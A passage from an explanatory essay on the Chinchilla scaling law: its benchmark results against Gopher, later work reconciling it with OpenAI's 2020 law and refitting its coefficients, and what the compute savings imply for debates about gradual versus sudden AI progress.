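The best known of these is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Given five worked examples, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla's score was higher than forecasters had expected for June 2023. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and guessing would give 25%. Chinchilla also led on BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks contributed by many researchers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these and some of the other tests.

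| Test | What it asks for | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension, high-school level | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia from memory, without examples | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Natural Questions | Facts from memory, with 64 examples | 35.5 | 28.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs, without examples | 43.6 | 29.5 |
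| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible continuation of a scene | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 |

The gains are large on trivia and reading comprehension but small or absent on several tests of common sense. Training on more text might explain the better recall, although the paper did not test that explanation.

Chinchilla, the smaller model, did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects: college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics (39% against 43%), moral scenarios (37% against 40%) and formal logic (33% against 36%). In all four, both models scored closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to 100%. Chinchilla led by eight points in high-school mathematics and by six in abstract algebra, so its lower scores in three subjects that involve formal reasoning aren't enough to conclude that it was worse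 at such reasoning. The models tied in two other subjects.

Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks, in some cases by more. Gopher was ahead by 17 points at detecting dark humor, by 16 at interpreting ambiguous newspaper headlines, by 10 on mathematical induction and by 3 on logical arguments. Chinchilla's better average score therefore did not guarantee a better score on a particular task, even though its loss was lower than Gopher's on every kind of text in the Pile.

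Chinchilla outperformed Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they had in common, although that model is more than seven times larger and took about 1.5 times as much compute to train. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it needs about a quarter of the compute for each token it produces, and much less memory.

More compute could still make up for a poor split between parameters and training tokens. In April 2022 Google released PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. PaLM used about five times Chinchilla's compute and beat it on a range of tasks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) replied in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* that their methods predicted this too. For PaLM's compute, they would have recommended 140 billion parameters and three trillion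 tokens.

### Limits of the evidence

Chinchilla and Gopher are the only two large models in the comparison. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once and tested nothing between these two models and the small experimental ones. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so applying the estimate from those budgets to Gopher's budget meant extrapolating by a factor of almost 200. Chinchilla's success shows that 70 billion parameters was a much better choice than 280 billion, but not whether it was better than 40 billion or 100 billion.

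Besides changing the number of parameters and tokens, DeepMind trained Chinchilla differently from Gopher. It used a newer version of the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, kept a more precise copy of those parameters during training, changed how it divided text into tokens, and drew on the parts of MassiveText in slightly different proportions. In a test with 680 million parameters, the newer algorithm and the more precise copy together gave a clearly lower loss than Gopher's setup, so some of Chinchilla's lead must come from these improvements. The main evidence for the new split comes from the small runs, where Hoffmann and colleagues could vary model size and the amount of text while keeping the rest of the method the same.

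All three estimates assume that the best model size follows a power law in compute, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. In the data, the line bends slightly at the high end, and fitting only the runs with the most compute gives a different projection from fitting only those with the least. Hoffmann and colleagues did not correct for this. If the bend continues, the best size at very large budgets is smaller than they projected, and so even further from the 2020 recommendation.

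The scaling analysis covers models trained for less than one full pass over their data, so almost every token was new to them. Chinchilla's own training repeated some text, with about 1.2 passes over the web pages in MassiveText and 3.4 over Wikipedia. The formula treats all D training tokens as new, and the experiments did not measure how much less a model learns from a repeated token.

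## Why OpenAI's 2020 law gave a different answer, and how Chinchilla's has held up

Chinchilla's success showed that DeepMind's advice was better than OpenAI's, but it didn't show where OpenAI had gone wrong. OpenAI had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while DeepMind found that it grows as C^0.50. The cause of this difference matters for how far to trust the newer law, because DeepMind used similar methods and could have made a similar mistake. Researchers first reproduced the discrepancy step by step in 2024, and found that DeepMind's own explanation accounted for little of it.

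### DeepMind's explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate schedule. OpenAI trained its models for 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate gradually over that whole span. To estimate how well a model would do after 10 billion tokens, it used the model's loss partway through the run, when the rate was still close to its peak. That loss is higher than it would be if the rate had been lowered over just 10 billion tokens, so OpenAI underestimated how well short runs could do.

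The penalty could distort the exponents if it were heavier at small budgets than at large ones. Small budgets would then seem to need extra text to make up for it. As compute rose and the penalty faded, the best amount of text would seem to grow slowly and the best model size quickly.

DeepMind had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. If it raised the loss equally in every run, the best split would stay the same. A difference in model size turned out to matter more than the schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues had also pointed out that most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

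### The parameters OpenAI left out

Two groups published new explanations in June 2024. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the gap to how OpenAI counted parameters. A language model first looks up each token in a table of numbers called an embedding. It finally calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, often with the same table. OpenAI left the parameters used in these two steps out of N, and the arithmetic they require out of C, because results for models of different depths then fell on a single curve.

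The omission matters mainly in small models, where the table can hold most of the parameters. In one set of test models from 2024, the smallest has 5.2 million parameters with the output layer and 0.33 million without it, while the largest has 902 million with it and 826 million without it. The largest is therefore 174 times the size of the smallest by the full count, but about 2,500 times by OpenAI's. Undercounting small models thus makes the best size appear to grow much faster than it does.

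Pearce and Song worked out what DeepMind would have found if it had counted like OpenAI and used equally small models. The table grows in proportion to a model's width, while the other parameters grow roughly as the cube of the width. This gives

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N is the count without the table and the constant comes from fitting DeepMind's list of models. The two parts are equal when N is about 10 million. Pearce and Song put this relation into the Chinchilla loss formula, generated artificial training curves for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, and fitted a power law to the best points. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's coefficients and 0.78 with a corrected set, close to OpenAI's 0.73.

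Their algebra also shows that model size counted this way does not follow a power law. With the corrected coefficients, the exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models, rises to almost 1 at around two million parameters, and settles at 0.51 for large models. OpenAI fitted one straight line across this bend and extended it to models a hundred times larger.

Pearce and Song checked the result by training five models with at most 4.6 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

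The same omission helps explain a disagreement about how fast the loss falls. OpenAI reported that loss falls as C^−0.057, or C^−0.050 after an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step. In DeepMind's formula, the part of the loss above E falls as C^−0.155, or C^−0.178 with the corrected coefficients. OpenAI's law has no E, so it implies that more compute would reduce even the loss that no model could remove. When Pearce and Song fitted a law of OpenAI's form to their artificial curves, they found that loss fell as C^−0.066 to C^−0.069.

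### Rebuilding OpenAI's experiment

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the 2020 experiment and corrected it one step at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They started from an exponent of 0.88, which OpenAI had measured and then adjusted to 0.73 because its batches were too large for short runs.

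| Method | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. At the smaller budgets, the best run would have ended before the warmup did, so small models needed extra text to get through it. DeepMind had suspected a similar distortion at the end of the learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters in the model.

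Their last correction was to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. OpenAI's standard batch contained about 524,000 tokens, so training a small model on a small budget adjusted its parameters only a few hundred times. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size, a learning rate and one other setting separately for each model size. The exponent on RefinedWeb was then within 0.6% of 0.5, and the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

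By these figures, the missing output layer accounts for 38% to 48% of the gap, depending on the dataset. The warmup accounts for about 30% and the optimizer settings for 25% to 31%. The shares would probably change if the corrections came in a different order.

Pearce and Song give the missing parameters a larger role partly because they start from 0.73, which already includes OpenAI's adjustment for batch size. But the two papers also disagree about the warmup. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer and restored both the undercount and the long warmup, they got 0.72, so in their experiments both faults were needed to produce OpenAI's figure. Pearce and Song's simulation produces that figure without any warmup. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence, since their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's and roughly matched OpenAI's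 scale.

Both groups reject learning-rate decay as the explanation for the gap, although they measured opposite effects from changing it. Matching the decay to each run lowered Porian and colleagues' exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, a small step in the direction DeepMind predicted. Pearce and Song found that switching from OpenAI's schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49. Differences of 0.03 in models this small are weak evidence of direction. Both groups also got about 0.5 without any decay, which is better evidence that decay doesn't explain the gap.

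This is because none of the best runs at these budgets used more than 10 billion tokens. Over that many tokens, OpenAI's schedule lowers the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so all of these runs had practically the same constant rate. Decay still improves the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that the improvement grows with compute, but it has little effect on how large the model should be.

DeepMind's explanation was partly right if "schedule" includes the warmup. Porian and colleagues consider this reading plausible but think DeepMind meant the decay, because the experiment DeepMind ran to support the explanation varied only the decay. Later researchers also took it to mean the decay.

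Porian and colleagues found these faults with experiments that used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, about 1% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, though they already knew what answer to look for. The effect of each fault shrinks as models grow, so OpenAI would probably have noticed the problem if it had run the same experiment with larger models.

### The refit of DeepMind's formula

DeepMind also made a mistake. Its fitted loss formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but its two other methods gave ratios near 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained at about that ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI investigated the discrepancy.

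Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a figure in the Chinchilla paper that plots each training run as a dot, with its position showing compute and model size and its color showing loss. They extracted the positions and colors from the image file, which gave them 245 of DeepMind's 400 or more runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses, all trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the formula again.

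| Coefficient | DeepMind's fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for N | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Only E and β clearly changed. The estimate of B is five times larger, but it is so imprecise that the difference is not statistically significant.

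DeepMind's estimate first looked suspicious because it was so precise, putting the exponent for parameters between 0.454 and 0.455 with 80% confidence. The equivalent interval from the refit is about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 runs for an interval that narrow.

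One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed the cause. The fitting program searches for the coefficients with the smallest total error and stops when further steps barely reduce it. DeepMind had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. The same thing happened when DeepMind refitted the formula to random samples of its data to measure the uncertainty. The coefficients hardly moved from their starting values, so the results of the repeated fits were nearly identical.

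The printed formula also rounds β to 0.28, which inflates the loss due to limited text by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. This rounding accounts for most of the formula's visible misfit, but the early stop still matters because even the unrounded coefficients fit the data significantly worse than the new ones.

The refit brings DeepMind's three methods into agreement. With Gopher's compute, the new coefficients give a best model of about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. They also change the estimate of how much compute Chinchilla saved. Several other works had relied on the old coefficients. Besiroglu and colleagues list some from their own organization and a well-known essay on whether training text would run out.

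For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is consistent with optimal ratios anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Three readings of the model sizes

A counting error had misled OpenAI, and DeepMind's parameter counts are also in doubt. The Chinchilla paper lists the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the counts from the dimensions with the standard formula, and none matched. Their counts were 3.6% to 15.2% lower than the printed ones. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four reproduced 44 of the 50. This leaves three possible sets of model sizes, the printed one and one from each formula, and it is unclear which DeepMind used in its analysis.

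The choice makes little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues used the recovered data to refit the formula with each set and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. The best ratio fell slightly with scale, by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether this trend is real.

They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio still stays constant as compute grows. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters makes the ratio vary with compute, because this changes the counts of small models by a much larger proportion than those of large ones. Subtraction makes the ratio appear to fall as compute grows, as it does in OpenAI's law. An error like OpenAI's could therefore overturn DeepMind's conclusion,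 but the discrepancies in DeepMind's table are too small to do so. The study does not test other possible sources of error, and it relies on the same few hundred runs as the refit.

### Bias in the fixed-budget method

DeepMind's fixed-budget method has a weakness that Czech and colleagues examined in 2026. Researchers have to guess the best model size before they choose which sizes to train. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the fitted curves give the right exponents but the wrong ratio. If the error changes from one budget to the next, the exponents are wrong as well. Published curves from DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek show signs of both problems.

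For Meta's Llama 3, Czech and colleagues found that the fixed-budget method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula. Using the higher count would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million. On DeepMind's data, they found that the method wasted 38% of the compute at Chinchilla's budget, or 12.5% after they filtered out unsuitable runs.

These figures depend on a loss formula that may not be quite right. It adds the effects of limited model size and limited training text as if they were separate. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which they interact. On Farseer, a large set of training runs, the new formula cut the error by about half within the range of the data and by two thirds when predicting larger models. For the most distant predictions, the improvement was only about 6%.

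The choice of training runs matters whichever formula researchers use. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines formulas fitted to runs that all have the same number of tokens per parameter. When these were used to predict runs at other ratios, Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation on average and OpenAI's explained 50%. A laboratory that trains models only at 20 tokens per parameter therefore learns little about whether another ratio would be better.

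### Equal growth and the exact ratio

For ordinary models trained on text, the finding that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate is now well established. All three methods give this result on DeepMind's runs, and Porian and colleagues reproduced it with different text and a different training setup. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that this roughly equal scaling follows from a general law in which both kinds of avoidable loss shrink with an exponent of one third, and finds support for this law in the Chinchilla and Farseer data.

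The finding that model size and training data should grow equally with compute is less well supported outside text. Czech and colleagues cite a model of speech and text whose published exponents imply that the best model size grows with compute (C) as C^0.61, rather than the C^0.5 of equal growth.

Estimates of the ratio itself still differ by a factor of two or more, even without DeepMind's faulty fit.

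| Estimate | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's formula as first fitted | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without the five unusual runs | about 20 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with them | about 26 |
| Porian and colleagues, OpenWebText2 | 11 to 22 |
| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb | 14 to 16 |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), two web collections | 10 to 12 |

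The law in *Neural Scaling Universality* suggests why the ratio is so hard to estimate precisely. If both exponents are one third, the best ratio is the text coefficient divided by the size coefficient, all cubed. A 26% change in one coefficient is therefore enough to double or halve the ratio. Better data or model design could easily cause such a change without affecting the exponents.

Researchers still disagree about whether better data lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters. DeepSeek reported that cleaner text favors larger models, with a model-size exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got about 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek trained on some of the text more than once. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared several methods of selecting training text and found about the same ratio for all of them.

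Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule's "tokens per parameter" can refer to all the parameters or only to the active ones. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that as models become sparser, the best total size rises and the best active size falls, at each of five compute budgets. Since training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, a sparser model should be trained on more tokens per active parameter. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training text and active parameters should still grow together, and that extra experts mostly change the constants.

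Getting the ratio of tokens to parameters somewhat wrong wastes little compute. If both exponents in the loss formula are one third, training at half or twice the best ratio takes only about 4% more compute to reach the same loss, and being off by a factor of four takes about 17% more. A wrong exponent wastes more, because it moves the ratio further from its best value as compute increases.

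## How much compute the correction saved, and which view of takeoff that supports

Christiano and Yudkowsky had framed their tests in terms of compute, so applying them to Chinchilla requires an estimate of how much compute the new split saved. The Chinchilla paper compares models at equal compute, so it doesn't show how much less compute a model exactly as good as Gopher would have needed. The loss formula can be used to estimate this, but the result depends heavily on the choice of coefficients.

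### A cheaper Gopher

With the coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues printed, Gopher's limited size adds 406.4 / (2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.052 to its loss, and its limited training text adds 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.251. The sum, 0.303, is Gopher's avoidable loss, the part above the 1.69 that no model can remove.

The cheapest model with the same loss has the same total, divided differently. At the best split αA / N^α equals βB / D^β, so size accounts for β / (α + β) of the avoidable loss, or 45%, and text for the other 55%. That makes 0.137 from size and 0.166 from text. Solving each term for its variable gives

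N = (406.4 / 0.137)^(1/0.34) ≈ 16 billion parameters,

D = (410.7 / 0.166)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens.

Training this model takes 6ND = 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while Gopher took 5.0 × 10²³, or 3.9 times as much. If the printed formula is right, DeepMind could have matched Gopher's loss with a model one seventeenth the size, using about a quarter of the compute.

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues roughly halves this figure. With their coefficients, Gopher's avoidable loss is 0.050 from limited size and 0.132 from limited text. The model that matches Gopher's loss with the least compute has 47 billion parameters, trains on 890 billion tokens and needs 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the ratio is 2.0. The original fit and the refit give almost the same total loss for Gopher (1.99 and 2.00), but the refit puts the unavoidable part higher, at 1.82, which leaves less loss that more text could have removed.

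Small errors in the avoidable loss matter a great deal here. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* inverts the printed formula to get the least compute for any loss L:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5.

An error of 1% in the avoidable loss therefore changes the calculated compute by more than 6%. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises Gopher's ratio from 3.1 to 3.9. The refit fits the recovered data best, so its ratio of 2.0 is the better estimate, but nobody could have known that in 2022.

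### PaLM and the nine million dollars

Google trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, on about 780 billion tokens. The same calculation gives a ratio of 3.6 with the printed coefficients and 1.7 with the refit. PaLM's training wasted a smaller share of its compute than Gopher's because it used more text per parameter.

In *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, Nardo (2022) estimated that Google could have saved 75% of PaLM's compute, or about $9 million out of $12 million. Nardo used the printed coefficients and assumed PaLM was trained on 585 billion tokens. Correcting the token count lowers the saving only to 72%. The refit lowers it to 42%, which would be about $5 million.

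### Saving compute and catching up

These ratios compare how much compute the old and new methods need to reach an old result. The compute-equivalent gain of Davidson and colleagues instead compares how much the two methods need to reach the new result. That gain is higher here because the new split saves more as models grow.

One can estimate the gain in this second sense by scaling up Gopher with the 2020 exponents until its loss matches that of the best model on Gopher's original budget. With the printed coefficients, this takes eight times the compute and produces a model with 1.3 trillion parameters trained on 530 billion tokens. With the refit, it takes 2.4 times the compute and produces a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 380 billion tokens, which is roughly the size of Megatron-Turing NLG but with 40% more training text.

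| Calculation | Printed coefficients | Same, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's compute ÷ least compute for the same loss | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| PaLM's compute ÷ least compute for the same loss | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Extra compute for Gopher to catch up under the 2020 rule | 8.0 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Extra compute for PaLM to catch up under the 2020 rule | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

All of these figures hold the rest of the training method fixed, so they exclude gains from the newer optimizer and the other changes that helped the real Chinchilla.

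Ho and colleagues used the two scaling laws to estimate the gain, without starting from any particular model. They took the lowest loss the 2020 law allows for a given compute budget and calculated how much compute is needed to reach it under Chinchilla's law. The gain was a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM. The method is rough because the two laws describe losses on different text.

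*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* avoids that problem by assuming the Chinchilla formula is true and applying it to the model sizes that the 2020 law recommends. The two rules recommend the same model at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the gain there is 1, meaning the correction saves no compute. The gain reaches 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and eventually grows roughly as the square root of compute. At Gopher's budget, the same formula gives a gain of about 13, or about 6 with the refitted coefficients.

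That is far more than the 3.9 or 2.0 calculated from Gopher itself, because DeepMind had not followed the 2020 law exactly. By this reconstruction, the law would have prescribed about 720 billion parameters and only 115 billion tokens for Gopher's budget. Nardo found the same pattern across 45 language models published between 2018 and 2022. Their size grew about threefold a year, whereas the 2020 law would have called for fourfold growth and Chinchilla's law for 2.4-fold growth. The models that laboratories actually trained are the fairer baseline for the takeoff dispute, since Christiano had asked for comparisons with real rivals.

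### The numbers against the 2021 criteria

We know of no public comment by Christiano or Yudkowsky on what Chinchilla means for their dispute, so the comparison below is our own.

| What would have counted in 2021 | Threshold | Printed coefficients | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clever idea beats spending more compute the old way (Christiano, for a few years later) | 4 times | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| An old result for less compute (Christiano) | 10 times | 3.9 | 2.0 |
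| DeepMind beats Google Brain on translation within a year (Christiano) | 10 times | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| A kink in the loss graph (Shulman) | "huge" | loss 3% lower | loss 1% lower |

The threshold of four concerned how much an idea helps compared with extra spending, so the catching-up figure is the right one to compare with it. Chinchilla easily passed the threshold on the coefficients available in 2022, but it fails on the refit. The results differ because the original fitting program stopped too early, so for two years anyone who did this calculation would have got the answer less favorable to Christiano.

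Even if the correction had clearly saved a factor of four, it would not have fully counted, because Christiano meant that threshold for a few years later. His threshold at the time was a factor of ten, and none of the estimates reaches it when the comparison is with an old result.

The third row is the closest to anything the two men discussed. Google announced PaLM only weeks after DeepMind announced Chinchilla, and Nardo complained that Google had wasted its money because DeepMind had not shared its results. But this row measures text prediction, not translation, and the gap is well short of tenfold.

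The measured improvement was slightly larger than the formula predicts. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, so Chinchilla's loss was about 4% lower. Some of that difference comes from other changes in training, and some may come from test passages in the larger training set. General text is only a stand-in here, because Shulman had asked for kinks in loss on programming or mathematics competition problems. He had also excluded kinks caused by more data, but it is open to interpretation whether that rules out the discovery that models should use more data and fewer parameters.

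### The discontinuity reading

On this reading, the gain matters because of where it came from. Language modeling was among the most competitive parts of AI, its laboratories watched the loss more closely than any other quantity, and at least five of them had spent heavily on very large models. A single paper from one laboratory then showed that all of them could have done better on the same budget. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said that his view allowed for occasional announcements like this, in which someone finds a new technique in a field that has already scaled up and beats the earlier large models.

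The old practice of adding parameters but not text also had less room to improve than the ratios suggest. With the printed coefficients, the shortage of text in the usual 300 billion training tokens adds 0.251 to the loss. The best model on Gopher's budget has a total avoidable loss of 0.246, so no model trained on 300 billion tokens could match it, whatever its size. With the unrounded coefficients, matching it would take about 190 times Gopher's compute, and with the refit, 4.9 times. The printed formula comes close to describing the kind of idea that Christiano said in 2021 would surprise him, one that made the difference between a method that did not scale and one that did.

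*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers historical support, concluding that progress was "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it can reconstruct between 2012 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing the LSTM, an older recurrent network, with the transformer and to moving from the 2020 split to Chinchilla's. Most of the other innovations it tested each gave less than a twofold gain. But the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the new split for only about 16%. The transformer's share also rests on experiments with models of at most 29 million parameters, extrapolated to compute budgets many thousands of times larger. When the researchers varied the difference between the two networks' scaling exponents by 25%, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

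PaLM doesn't fit this reading well. Ho and colleagues think Google probably trained it before the new scaling law was available, yet it was trained on more than twice as much text as its predecessors. So at least one laboratory was already moving beyond the usual 300 billion tokens.

Competition was also less intense than it looks. Christiano expected companies to run out of cheap improvements only once a single improvement cost $100 million or more. This mistake wasted $5 million to $9 million of a $12 million training run, so it belongs to the earlier period, when he expected cheap improvements to remain.

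### The gradualist reading

A gradualist can argue from the refit, which implies that the new split halved the compute needed to match Gopher. That is a normal amount of progress for less than a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss on text halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists this with two other estimates, which imply halving times of 6 and 7½ months. At these rates, a factor of 2.0 equals six to eight months of progress, and a factor of 3.9 equals about 12 to 16 months. At the slower rate Shulman cited in 2021, a doubling every 16 months, the two factors would equal about 16 and 32 months.

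The discovery was also an ordinary piece of measurement. DeepMind trained several hundred small models, plotted the results and found the combination of model size and training text that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The architecture stayed the same, and so did the loss to expect from a given size and amount of text, since one smooth formula describes both Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher's combination was a poor one for its compute, while Chinchilla used the same compute with a combination close to the best.

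PaLM outperformed Chinchilla within weeks, which showed that spending more money could produce the same improvement. PaLM also had improvements of its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spending, but a rival with a larger budget evidently easily overtook the better method.

Jumps seem to have become smaller since the transformer, as Christiano expected. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at a factor of 7.2, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They also cite an earlier comparison in which a transformer matched a 2014 English-to-French translation system with 1/61 of the compute. Chinchilla's gain is smaller than both 7.2 and 61 unless it is calculated with the printed coefficients and the catching-up measure.

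Other techniques complicate that trend. Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements made after training and found that most helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have on some benchmark. Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth a more than ninefold increase on many tests, although each answer then took about ten times as much compute to produce. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was worth a more than 3,900-fold increase on that task and nothing on many others. These gains are mostly narrow, and Davidson and colleagues warn against treating them as equivalent to actual increases in training compute. Christiano had already discounted similar cases in 2021 because few people had yet tried to do well on the tests involved. Chinchilla's gain is smaller but harder to discount for that reason, because the model improved the loss on every kind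 of text in the Pile and laboratories had been working to reduce loss for years.

Chinchilla's gain equals eight months of average progress, which makes it a modest jump but doesn't show that the rest of the progress came in small steps. The estimates of average progress cover years that include the transformer and, at the end, Chinchilla itself. The average would be the same if progress had come in a few jumps with little between them.

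### When a gain depends on scale

Chinchilla's correction saved almost no compute for small models and a lot for the largest ones, which bears on whether a software intelligence explosion could produce a fast takeoff. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software, and the better software speeds up the next round of improvement without new hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a University of Chicago team's survey, which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. If that continues, a shortage of chips would hold back the explosion.

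Chinchilla only partly fits this account. The benefit required large compute budgets, and confirming it took a training run that used as much compute as Gopher's. But Porian and colleagues later found the right exponents with small models, so an automated researcher restricted to small experiments might have found the correction but been unable to benefit from it.

Past efficiency gains may also have come from fewer ideas than the figures suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that much of the measured gain may come from using a few scale-dependent changes at ever larger scale. If so, the discoveries were rare and sudden, but their benefits arrived gradually as laboratories bought more chips. Each side of the dispute predicted part of that pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise argues that such algorithms can support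 a case for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

Chinchilla departed from the gradual pattern in that laboratories could get the accumulated benefit with their next training run. When DeepMind found the better split between model size and training data, laboratories already had compute budgets at which it reduced the compute needed by a factor of two or more.

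### Doubts about the laws themselves

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, drew a different lesson in a comment on Nardo's post. He thought Chinchilla should mainly weaken confidence in the generality and usefulness of scaling laws. He said the existing recipe for language models clearly would not scale to general intelligence, because people learn language from orders of magnitude less text. He also suspected that models trained on ever more of the internet were memorizing the tests.

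Nardo's post contains a better argument for this distrust than Cannell's comment does. A mistaken scaling law can discourage laboratories from running the experiment that would show the mistake. According to the 2020 law, training on more than about 300 billion tokens of text was a poor use of compute, so laboratories had little reason to try it and find out that it helped.

The later history supports a limited version of Cannell's view. Researchers traced the 2020 error to specific faults in small models, and once they had corrected these, the two laws agreed on how model size and training text should grow with compute. We would expect less agreement if scaling laws were generally worthless. But DeepMind's formula was wrong enough to double the estimate of how much compute its discovery had saved, even though it fitted hundreds of runs and led to a successful model. A scaling law can therefore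 be accurate enough for choosing a model's size but too inaccurate for estimating how much compute a change saves.

Cannell's claim about general intelligence goes much further than the evidence from Chinchilla. Language models do need far more text than people, but how much text a model needs and how capable it can become are separate questions. Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a language model, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November 2026. That result makes Cannell's confidence look misplaced, although developers have changed how they train models a good deal since 2022.

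Distrust of scaling laws weakens the gradualist view more than the discontinuity view, because gradualists rely on trends to predict what comes next. Even a perfectly reliable law for text would not prove that takeoff will be slow. The shape of the curve may depend mainly on the text that models learn from, and a system that learns from problems it generates itself could improve along a steeper curve. Progress could also be smooth until AI can do research on its own, then accelerate sharply because such systems work faster than people. Gradualists see a smooth curve in the Chinchilla results, but it covers only the period before that point.

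### What would have separated the two views

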